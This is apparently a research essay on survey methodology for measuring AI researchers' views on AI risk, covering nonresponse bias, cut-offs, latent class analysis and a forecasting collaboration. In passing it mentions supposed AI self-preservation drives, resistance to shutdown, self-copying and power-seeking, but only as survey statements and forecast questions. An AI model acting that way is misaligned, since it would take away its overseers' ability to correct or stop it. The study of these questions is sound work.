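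Grace tested part of this problem in 2022 by sending invitations under different logos and affiliations, including Oxford and MIRI. AI Impacts reports response rates of 8% to 9% for every combination of logos, before reminders raised the total to about 17%. This wasn't a careful experiment, because Grace kept changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. It also compared only the number of people who answered, so it would miss the effect if a MIRI logo attracted some worried researchers and drove away as many sceptics.

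About 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Even if none of them was worried, including them would lower an observed 40% share of worried respondents only to 34%. Most of them probably left before seeing any mention of extinction, which AI Impacts first brought up on the third page.

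### What the comparison with non-respondents showed

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The differences were moderate:

| Group | Presence among respondents | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same median extinction estimate as academics (5%) |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
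| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to answer as the average | Little difference |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to answer as the average | Higher median extinction estimate (10% against 5%) |

These imbalances can't have distorted the results much. Women were about a tenth of the researchers. Even if they were 20 percentage points less likely than men to be worried, their underrepresentation would raise the overall share of worried respondents by only about 0.6 points. The shortage of researchers from Asia would lower it.

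But the comparison covers only traits people can look up. Two men of the same age at the same university can hold opposite views on AI, and if only the worried one answers, the table won't reveal the bias.

Respondents' interest in the subject is more closely related to their opinions. In the survey, 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on existential risk from AI. If all of them were worried, removing them would lower an observed 40% share of worried respondents to 33%. Among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

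This is good evidence that committed activists didn't produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence on whether the absence of sceptics skewed the figure, because removing worried respondents doesn't supply the answers of sceptics who didn't take the survey.

Two tables in the paper conflict. One shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The other gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. Both can't be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must be above 10% too. Until somebody explains the conflict, neither table reliably shows how opinions differ between the groups.

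### The argument over how much bias remained

In an online discussion of the 2023 results, one critic argued that a 15% response rate made the survey weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Unconcerned researchers might never have opened it, and the critic pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

AI Impacts considers a 15% response rate normal for such a survey. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%. That is a fair defence of the team's competence, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

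A defender of the survey estimated how much response bias could have changed its 40% figure. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer, the true figure might be about 20%. The defender thought a bias that large was implausible because the invitation gave people little reason to respond according to their views on risk. The largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5 to 1, so the defender suggested that the true figure might be 30% or 50%.

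The critic's impression that few researchers worry came partly from conversations with two computer science professors. Another participant in the discussion asked why those conversations would be less biased than the survey, and friends and colleagues are indeed a self-selected sample too.

Response rates could still differ more by opinion than by demographic group. Chooi's election data offer a rough comparison. Among confirmed voters, the election survey typically missed Trump's share in a state by about 12 points. For a candidate with half the vote, an error that large means that other candidates' supporters were about 1.6 times as likely as his to be in the sample. Voters' politics may affect their trust in pollsters more than researchers' views on AI affect their response to a vague e-mail, but a ratio of 1.5 among researchers is not far-fetched.

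The defender's range of 30% to 50% therefore seems reasonable, though the true figure may lie outside it. Grace (2023) similarly accepted that worried researchers might have been more likely to answer the 2022 survey, but expected the effect to be small. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, 18% of all researchers would be worried, which is far too many to dismiss as a fringe.

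### Asking the people who refused

The most direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom suspected that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely, or the idea confused, had ignored their questionnaire. They chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited researchers, and urged them by personal e-mail to answer. They left out the AGI conferences because the attendees seemed biased the other way. They also left out the Greek society because it was too similar to the most-cited group and they had no record of which of its members had replied.

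Three people answered, one philosopher and two of the most-cited researchers. The two researchers' average date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2025, 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected such machines later than respondents did, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement. They compared only dates, so their comparison does not show whether non-respondents expected advanced AI to be friendly.

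The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, explained why he did not answer the survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and thought that even formulating the questions was a waste of time.

Müller and Bostrom had anticipated this reaction. In their letter to the most-cited researchers, they asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they wrote in the same letter that the answers would appear in a forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a sceptic could guess the organisers' views before seeing the questions.

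As Dreyfus's refusal shows, non-response is most likely to hide the view that the question is badly posed. People who expect AI to be safe or catastrophic can say so in the survey, but people who reject the question can express that by throwing the survey away, as Dietterich did with ESPAI. Adding "the question is badly posed" as an answer helps only if those people open the survey.

The 2024 ESPAI included a link that let people quickly say why they were declining. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they didn't want the results to support slowing AI down or to draw attention away from present-day problems. AI Impacts says this might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their views, but doubts that the figure is so high. If 10% did, and all of them were unworried while the other non-respondents resembled the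 respondents, then a survey in which 40% of respondents were worried would imply that 37% of everyone invited was.

With 12 replies, that is only a guess. People who say they have no time may also be expressing an opinion, because they might have found time for a subject that worried them.

### A second survey of the same list

Response rates can vary a lot even among the same researchers. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues invited a random selection of 10,550 people from ESPAI's 2023 list to a survey on whether AI systems could have feelings or perceptions of their own (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Of the 9,407 who received the e-mail, 582 answered, a response rate of 6.2%.

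Like Grace's team, they paid $50 and sent a neutral invitation, which revealed only that the survey was related to AI. The survey took a median of 30 minutes, about twice as long as ESPAI, and 14% of those who started didn't finish. It also arrived about seven months after ESPAI, so some people may have been tired of surveys.

The median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. If 40% of respondents to this survey gave a particular answer, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 96% without any assumption about how non-respondents would have answered.

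Two surveys sent to the same list of people can provide a simple test of bias if they share a question. Suppose 15% of people answer one survey and 6% answer the other, and 40% of respondents to each say they are worried. That would suggest that willingness to answer has little to do with worry, at least between those response rates. If the figure were 50% in the survey with fewer replies, worried people would probably be more willing to answer. The surveys would have to run close together, so that opinions had little time to change.

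### Which remedies work

Some remedies reduce bias, while others only reveal it. Most of the common checks can reveal demographic differences between respondents and nonrespondents but can easily miss differences in opinion.

| Remedy | Can it reduce bias by opinion? | Can it detect bias by opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the topic | Yes | No |
| Reminders | Somewhat | Only by comparing early and late replies |
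| Payment | Probably | Yes, if the amount varies at random |
| Comparing demographics | No | No |
| Weighting | Only the part linked to measured traits | No |
| Following up non-respondents | Yes | Yes, if most of them reply |

Hiding the survey's topic takes little effort and should be routine. Organisers still have to tell people enough for informed consent, and if the survey becomes famous, its topic is hard to hide the next year.

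Reminders brought ESPAI many more respondents, and they also allow a simple test for nonresponse bias. People who answer only after the fourth e-mail are probably more like those who never answer than people who reply within the hour are. If, for example, 46% of early respondents are worried but only 34% of late ones, the true share is probably below the average of the two. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison among their checks. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because late respondents may simply be busy, while some people, such as Dreyfus, would not have answered however many reminders they received.

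Payment gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their opinions, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Grace doubted that it had made much difference in 2022, while the 2023 trial found a clear effect. One of the organisers later said that an offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Payment may also appeal more to students than to well-paid company staff, which would replace one imbalance with another.

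Varying the payment at random is more informative than paying everyone the same. Suppose 150 of 1,000 researchers answer when given the usual offer, and 40% of them are worried. Organisers offer $500 to a separate random group of 1,000, and 400 answer, of whom 29% are worried. About 22% of the additional 250 respondents must then be worried. If the 600 who still don't answer resemble those 250, the true share is about 25%.

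Chooi mentions work by Bailey that uses random variation of this kind to calculate Meng's correlation for a poll. AI Impacts also lists paying some respondents much more as a possible improvement. The 2023 trial could have served the same purpose, but with only about 1,000 people in each group, it would have detected only a large difference in opinion.

Weighting gives more influence to respondents from groups with low response rates. It works if the people in each group who did not reply, such as women, hold similar views to those in the group who did. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 researchers in the running example work in industry and 500 in universities, and that 125 in each group are worried. If 24% of the worried researchers and 12% of the others answer, each group supplies 75 respondents. The sample then matches the population by employer, so weighting by employer changes nothing.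 The estimated share of worried researchers stays at 40%, while the true share is 25%.

The choice of weights can also affect the result. Chooi cites a 2016 exercise in which different reasonable ways of weighting the same raw poll gave very different forecasts. The "effective sample size" that many weighted surveys report can mislead too. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, the usual version measures only the precision lost through unequal weights. Unlike Meng's version, it ignores bias that the weights fail to remove.

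Chooi cut the typical error in the 2024 election survey's estimate of Trump's share from 13 points to 5 by using the correlation from 2016. Nobody can do this yet for surveys about friendly AI, because there is no record of what all AI researchers think.

A short follow-up of non-respondents is the best remedy if organisers put enough effort into it. Suppose they draw 100 names at random from the 850 non-respondents and persuade all 100 to answer one question. If 22 are worried, the estimate for the whole group is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 22%, or about 25%. Because only 100 non-respondents were sampled, this estimate has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, which is far narrower than the original range of 6% to 91%.

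If only half of the 100 reply, and 11 of those 50 are worried, the range without assumptions is 15% to 58%, which is much narrower than before but still too wide to settle most arguments. Organisers should therefore pay to reach nearly all of a small group, by telephone or in person if necessary, before paying for thousands more ordinary replies.

One reader of Grace's results suggested adding a couple of questions to the registration form for a big AI conference. Almost everyone who registers would presumably answer, including people who delete every survey they receive. The form would cover only attendees, and a conference might not agree to it. But two questions with a 95% response rate would better measure how common each position is among attendees than a long questionnaire that 15% complete.

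## Assigning respondents to camps

Survey organisers can assign respondents to camps in different ways, and the same person can end up in different camps depending on the method. Suppose a machine-learning researcher calls herself an optimist about AI, gives human extinction a 5% chance, and believes that advanced AI will resist being switched off. If the organisers go by her own label, she is an optimist. If they count everyone who gives extinction at least a 5% chance as worried, she is worried, but if they set the cutoff at 10%, she isn't. A statistical method that groups respondents by all their answers might place her with people who think AI will be uncontrollable.

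### Labels

Asking respondents which camp they belong to is the easiest method, but the camps' names carry approval or contempt. Field gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in a debate that has started to turn tribal. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 30% may still reject the label "doomer", especially among colleagues. In ESPAI, more than half of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely to misunderstandings of AI research. Calling oneself an optimist carries less stigma, so self-chosen labels probably undercount worried respondents.

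The labels also describe different things, since "doomer" refers to what somebody expects to happen and "accelerationist" to what somebody wants. Grace and colleagues report that 35% of ESPAI respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. But 47% of those who saw the general extinction question gave at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who chose slower progress belonged to that 47%, about 12% of researchers would fit neither label, because they see at least a 10% danger but didn't choose slower progress.

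Milder labels such as "optimist" can hide worry about extreme outcomes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, of whom 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. Some of those optimists may also have been worried. Roughly a third of ESPAI's respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so they would count as worried under a 5% cut-off.

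The labels organisers give people are no more reliable. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 43 of the 170 replies came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Yet only 20 respondents across all four groups named philosophy as their home discipline, while 107 named computer science.

Asking respondents to label themselves is still worthwhile, as long as the question comes last. Somebody who has just called themselves a doomer will probably answer the next question like one. The organisers can also compare the label with the earlier answers and see, for example, how many people with a P(doom) of 30% call themselves doomers.

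### Cut-offs

Assigning respondents by a cut-off on a single answer avoids the social meaning of labels and is easy to check, but the size of the worried camp depends on where the organisers set the cut-off. On each of ESPAI's four questions about extinction-level outcomes, more than half of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. With the same answers, a 10% cut-off puts between 38% and 51% of respondents in that camp, depending on the question. The lowest figure is for the question about the overall outcome of advanced AI.

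Most respondents who change camps when the cutoff moves from "at least 5%" to "at least 10%" are those who answered exactly 5%. On the extinction question with no deadline, the median answer was 5%, so at most half of respondents gave more than 5%. Since 47% gave 10% or more, at most about 3% answered strictly between 5% and 10%. Using "more than 5%" instead of "at least 10%" therefore makes little difference to who is in the camp, but using "at least 5%" makes a large one.

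Small slips in wording matter for the same reason. Grace and colleagues write in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave "greater than 10%", and in another that they gave "at least 10%". "At least 10%" is right for the question about loss of control, which produced the 51%. The median answer to that question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had given more than 10%.

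Counting only researchers who answered about 20% or higher as "worried" would shrink the camp further, to roughly one in four. The middle half of the answers to the question with no deadline spans 19 percentage points, so the top quarter must begin somewhere between 19% and 24%.

A 10% cut-off separates a respondent who answers 9% from one who answers 10%, and puts the second in the same camp as someone who answers 90%. Organisers who use a cut-off should choose it before they see the data and also publish the camp's size at several other cut-offs.

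### Field's two viewpoints

Field looked for camps in the pattern of respondents' answers. He e-mailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

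The statements came from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to arguments about AI risk, and reworked the top nine into statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
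|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
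| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that some of these answers were correlated. People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch is enough, and they wanted AGI sooner. He called this the "AI as a controllable tool" viewpoint. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He called this the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" viewpoint. This second group was also more familiar with safety concepts. Answers to the statement about AI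 welfare had little correlation with either viewpoint.

The paper's analysis clusters beliefs rather than people, so it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints". The same statements would still correlate if researchers were spread evenly from unworried to very worried, just as height and shoe size correlate without dividing adults into two groups. The correlations may also be modest. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. He chose the statements for the diagram because they had the strongest correlations, so it makes the viewpoints look tidier than the full set of nine would.

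Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of people who hold each viewpoint, but the published percentages show that the two overlap. Of Field's respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, and so hold a typical belief from each side. These beliefs are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

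Comparisons between professions are less reliable than the total of 111 respondents suggests. The paper reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did other work. No whole number of people out of 111 gives 66.3%, but all four figures fit 86 answers: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. It is plausible to infer that only 86 people gave their profession, because only 87 reached the final third of the survey. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with answers from just seven people.

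The groups are so small that chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.4 between academics and industry on the off switch, so the observed difference (2.93 against 2.71) is not evidence of a real one. The gap between academics and safety researchers is 1.64, more than three times what chance would typically produce, so it is probably real for the people Field reached. But if there were only seven safety researchers, one person changing their answer from 1 to 5 would move the group's average by more than half a point.

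The viewpoints also don't match the positions on friendly AI very well. LeCun would fit the tool viewpoint. Russell thinks the problem can be solved and Yampolskiy doesn't, but both would presumably fit the agent viewpoint because none of the nine statements is about whether it can be solved.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding hidden groups of people from patterns of answers, and it estimates how large each group is. It starts from the assumption that everybody belongs to exactly one camp, and that each camp has its own probability of giving each answer. Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, give the formula for the probability that a randomly chosen person produces a particular pattern of answers:

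P(pattern) = Σ (over camps) [camp's share × P(answer 1 | camp) × P(answer 2 | camp) × …]

To calculate the probability of a set of answers, one multiplies each camp's share by the probability that a member would give each of those answers, then adds the results across camps. The multiplication is valid only if answers are independent within each camp. Among members of the tool camp, for example, trusting the off switch must not make someone more or less likely to think the risks are overstated. Any correlation between answers in the whole sample must come from combining camps that answer differently.

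Suppose 60% of researchers belong to a "tool" camp and 40% to an "agent" camp, and that they answer three yes-or-no questions with these (invented) probabilities of saying yes:

| Question | Tool camp | Agent camp |
|---|---|---|
| Can we always turn off an AI that misbehaves? | 80% | 10% |
| Will advanced AI develop self-preservation drives? | 30% | 90% |
| Are catastrophic risks overstated? | 70% | 20% |

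One respondent, Emil, answers no, yes, no. For the tool camp, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0108. For the agent camp, it is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.2592. Together they make 0.27, so about 27% of researchers should give Emil's three answers. The probability that Emil belongs to the agent camp is the agent camp's part of that total:

0.2592 / 0.27 = 96%

The same calculation for all eight possible patterns, assuming 1,000 respondents, gives:

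| Off switch, drives, overstated | People | Chance of belonging to the agent camp |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, yes | 236 | Under 1% |
| Yes, no, no | 104 | 3% |
| Yes, yes, yes | 108 | 7% |
| No, no, yes | 66 | 11% |
| Yes, yes, no | 72 | 40% |
| No, no, no | 54 | 53% |
| No, yes, yes | 90 | 72% |
| No, yes, no | 270 | 96% |

If the organisers assign everybody to their more likely camp, they will misplace about 108 of the 1,000 people, even though they know the true probabilities. They will also count 414 people in the agent camp instead of 400. Adding up the probabilities in the last column, weighted by the number of people, gives 400, so it is better to estimate a camp's size from the probabilities than from the number of people assigned to it.

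In a real survey, nobody knows in advance what share of respondents belongs to each camp or how likely each camp is to give each answer. The software starts with a guess at these values, calculates each person's probability of belonging to each camp, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Researchers run it from many random starting points because it sometimes stops at a poor solution.

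Three questions are barely enough to fit the two-camp model, which has seven unknowns (one share and six answer probabilities). The eight answer patterns provide only seven independent pieces of information, because their frequencies must add up to 100%. The model could therefore match almost any set of answers that two camps might produce, so a good match would not be evidence for it. Wurpts and Geiser advise against using fewer than five questions. They simulated surveys of different sizes and found that samples of 70 were unworkable under nearly all the conditions they tried, though better questions, or more of them, partly made up for a small sample.

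Common advice is to have at least 300 to 500 respondents, which would rule out Field's survey. ESPAI was large enough overall, but far fewer people answered any particular set of its questions.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied the method to nine questions about AI risk that the Pew Research Center had put to 5,255 American adults. The researchers found four classes and named them Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). The respondents were members of the public, so these shares don't describe experts. The researchers chose the names after seeing the answers, and people in the "Extreme Alarm" class might object to that label as strongly as some researchers object to "doomer".

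### Choosing the number of camps

The software doesn't decide how many camps there are. Researchers fit a model with one camp, then two, then three, and compare the results. An additional camp almost always improves the fit, because it gives the model more numbers to adjust, so they need a way to penalise complexity. The most popular measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

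Here k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of respondents, and L is the probability of the actual answers under the model. A lower BIC is better. With nine yes-or-no questions, each extra camp adds ten quantities (its share and nine answer probabilities). With 500 respondents, this raises the penalty, k × ln(n), by 10 × ln(500), or about 62 points, so a third camp improves the BIC only if it lowers the other term, −2 ln(L), by more than that.

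Another approach is to simulate many surveys in which only two camps exist, and see how often adding a third improves the fit as much as it did in the real data. If that rarely happens, the third camp is probably not due to chance.

Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) examined 313 analyses in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* and found that studies with more respondents tended to report more classes (a correlation of about 0.4). The number of camps a survey finds may therefore partly reflect how many people answered it. Sorgente and colleagues also stress that no single number is correct. Statistical measures often disagree, and researchers have to consider whether the groups make sense.

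Researchers commonly reject solutions in which any class contains less than 5% of the sample or fewer than 50 people, because such small classes are often quirks of the data. In a survey about friendly AI, this rule could remove a real camp. If 4% of AI researchers agree with Yampolskiy that no amount of work will make advanced AI controllable, a survey of 500 would include about 20 of them, and a researcher following the rule would merge them with other pessimists. Researchers could count them without modelling by asking respondents directly whether friendliness is possible.

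### People who fit none of the camps

Latent class analysis gives every respondent a probability of being in each camp. These probabilities add up to 100%, so the method cannot show that someone belongs to no camp. Somebody who answers no to all three questions in the example has a 53% chance of being in the agent camp, so their camp is effectively unknown. If the organisers assigned only respondents with a probability of at least 80% for one camp, they would leave out 216 of the 1,000. Reporting that group as "unclassified" is more honest than assigning each person in it to a camp.

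Entropy is a common measure of how cleanly a model sorts people, and it runs from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Sorgente and colleagues report that most guides list 0.8 as acceptable. The invented example scores about 0.63, although its camps disagree strongly on every question.

Some respondents are hard to place because they worry about other risks. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when the real problem was "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This person takes catastrophe seriously but might reject both the tool and the agent descriptions. A model can reveal such a camp only if the questionnaire includes statements its members would agree with.

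When respondents leave questions blank, the usual software estimates their camp from the answers they did give, assuming that the blanks don't depend on the missing opinions. That is reasonable for someone who ran out of time, but not for someone who skipped every question about superintelligence because they consider the idea confused. The software will spread such people across camps they would reject. The organisers can prevent this by counting "the question is badly posed" as an answer. People who choose it repeatedly may then show up as a separate class.

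### Q methodology

In the 1930s, the psychologist William Stephenson developed a different way to find viewpoints, called Q methodology. The researcher collects a wide range of opinions about a topic and picks a few dozen statements that cover them. Each participant then sorts the statements onto a grid, from those they agree with most to those they disagree with most. Each column has a fixed number of places, so nobody can strongly agree with everything.

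Field looked for beliefs that go together by correlating statements across people. A Q study instead correlates people across statements to find those who think alike. The researcher then uses factor analysis, a method for summarising many correlations, to reduce the individual sortings to a few typical ones, each of which represents a viewpoint. *Profiling Internet Users' Participation in Social Change Agendas* recommends Q studies for discovering the positions that people in a debate actually hold, in place of categories drawn up by observers.

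The Gates interviews would be a good starting point for a Q study of friendly AI. If researchers asked 40 varied experts to sort 50 statements, they might find that "tool" and "agent" are opposite ends of one viewpoint, or that the people who expect uncontrollable AI divide into those who think alignment is solvable and those who don't. They would also learn which statements the camps agree on, and that would help anyone writing a compromise.

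A Q study can't show how common a viewpoint is. *Software Engineering Research Community Viewpoints on Rapid Reviews* (2019) explains that the method aims for comprehensive and diverse opinions rather than a representative sample. If 10 of the 40 experts share a viewpoint, that may only mean that the researcher sought out people like them. It makes sense to run the Q study first, then turn its viewpoints into a short questionnaire and give that to a random sample.

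### Testing whether opinion is a continuum

Researchers may differ only in how worried they are, as people differ in height, rather than fall into separate camps. Any grouping would then be a matter of convenience, but latent class analysis would often produce several groups anyway. This is sometimes called the "salsa effect", because the groups are only mild, medium and hot versions of the same thing. A warning sign is that one class scores higher than the next on every question, so their lines on a graph never cross. None of the analyses that Sorgente and colleagues reviewed mentioned this problem, and of those that reported which models they had compared, only 60% had included a single-class model.

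The same doubt applies to the American classes. Rafe and colleagues found that classes more concerned about AI also saw worse driving problems in their communities, such as speeding and drunk driving. They read this as evidence of underlying worldviews, but it could also mean that the classes partly measure how readily people call anything a serious problem. However, trust mattered more than the level of concern when people compared AI drivers with human ones, so concern doesn't explain everything.

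Taxometric methods are designed to distinguish separate groups from a continuum. One is MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut". Suppose 1,000 researchers have estimated the chance of extinction and rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expect AI to resist shutdown. The analyst ranks the researchers by their extinction estimates, cuts the ranking at some point, and subtracts the average shutdown rating below the cut from the average above it. The analyst then repeats the calculation at other cuts.

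If there are two camps of 500, with everybody in the less worried camp rating shutdown resistance at 20 and everybody in the other at 80, the difference is greatest when the cut falls exactly between them. If the ratings rise evenly from 0 to 100 along the ranking, the difference is the same everywhere:

| Share of people below the cut | Difference with two camps | Difference on a continuum |
|---|---|---|
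| 10% | 33 points | 50 points |
| 50% | 60 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 33 points | 50 points |

Real answers are messier than this. *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* shows the usual solution, which is to simulate one dataset with groups and one without, then see which produces curves more like those from the real data.

The test can go wrong if the organisers recruited the camps separately. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of conditions such as autism and ADHD. Many of the studies that found a distinct category had combined clinic patients with people recruited elsewhere. The team used simulations to show that combining groups this way consistently produces false categories from continuous data, because it leaves out most of the people in the middle.

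Field's sample has some of this problem, because he added fellows from a safety programme to a list of mostly conference authors. The problem is much worse in a structured debate that recruits one worried group and one sceptical group, since the participants will look like two camps whatever the profession as a whole thinks. The test needs a sample from a single list, such as ESPAI's, with enough people at the worried end to form a visible group if one exists. ESPAI's anonymised data are public, so researchers could at least try the test on the questions that enough of the same people answered.

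If opinion turns out to be a continuum, the organisers can give each person a score instead of assigning them to camps. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) does this, comparing AI experts with the public on scales of perceived risk, benefit and overall value. Any dividing line would then have to be justified by something outside the answers, as *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* argues for psychiatric diagnoses. For example, a government that has decided to block any AI system with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe has a good reason to ask how many experts put the risk above 1%.

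## Panels that question the same experts repeatedly

Organisers have to question the same people again to find out whether individual researchers have moved from one camp to another. A single survey can't show this, and two separate surveys don't help much. If 40% of respondents are worried in 2025 and 40% in 2026, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a quarter of the worried people relaxed while the same number of others became alarmed.

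Unlike respondents to a 16-minute questionnaire, experts who work together for weeks or years can also give their reasons and respond to each other's. They can forecast events a year or two away, and the organisers can later check who was right.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mainly about geopolitics. The AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did. The two groups exchanged arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. Some readers, however, wondered whether many participants had ever engaged seriously with the case for AI risk.

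The Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 22 people for their opposing opinions. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously.

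For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk. These questions would usually be answered by 2030. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
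| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but the sceptics' arguments don't explain the whole drop. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

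Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap that remained. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

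A crux can change one person's estimate a lot without reducing their disagreement with someone else. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, a good crux might be an event with a 20% chance of happening that would raise her estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. (For her estimates to be consistent, the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 1%.) But the sceptics' best cruxes concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's mostly concerned alignment research, so news that changed one group's estimates would often leave the other's unchanged.

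The groups disagreed mainly about the more distant future: how soon AI would far surpass people in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out.

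Of those four disagreements, only the one about goals is directly about whether AI will be friendly, so a 20-point gap in P(doom) is a poor measure of how far apart the two groups were on that question. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. Several called a 1% risk high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose equal numbers of sceptics and concerned participants, so their project can't show how common either view is. The two groups also differed in profession, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned participants were. Distrust of long arguments may therefore be a habit of good forecasters more than of people who think AI is safe. The project counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe, so somebody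 who expected AI to take control and leave billions of people alive could honestly have answered 0%.

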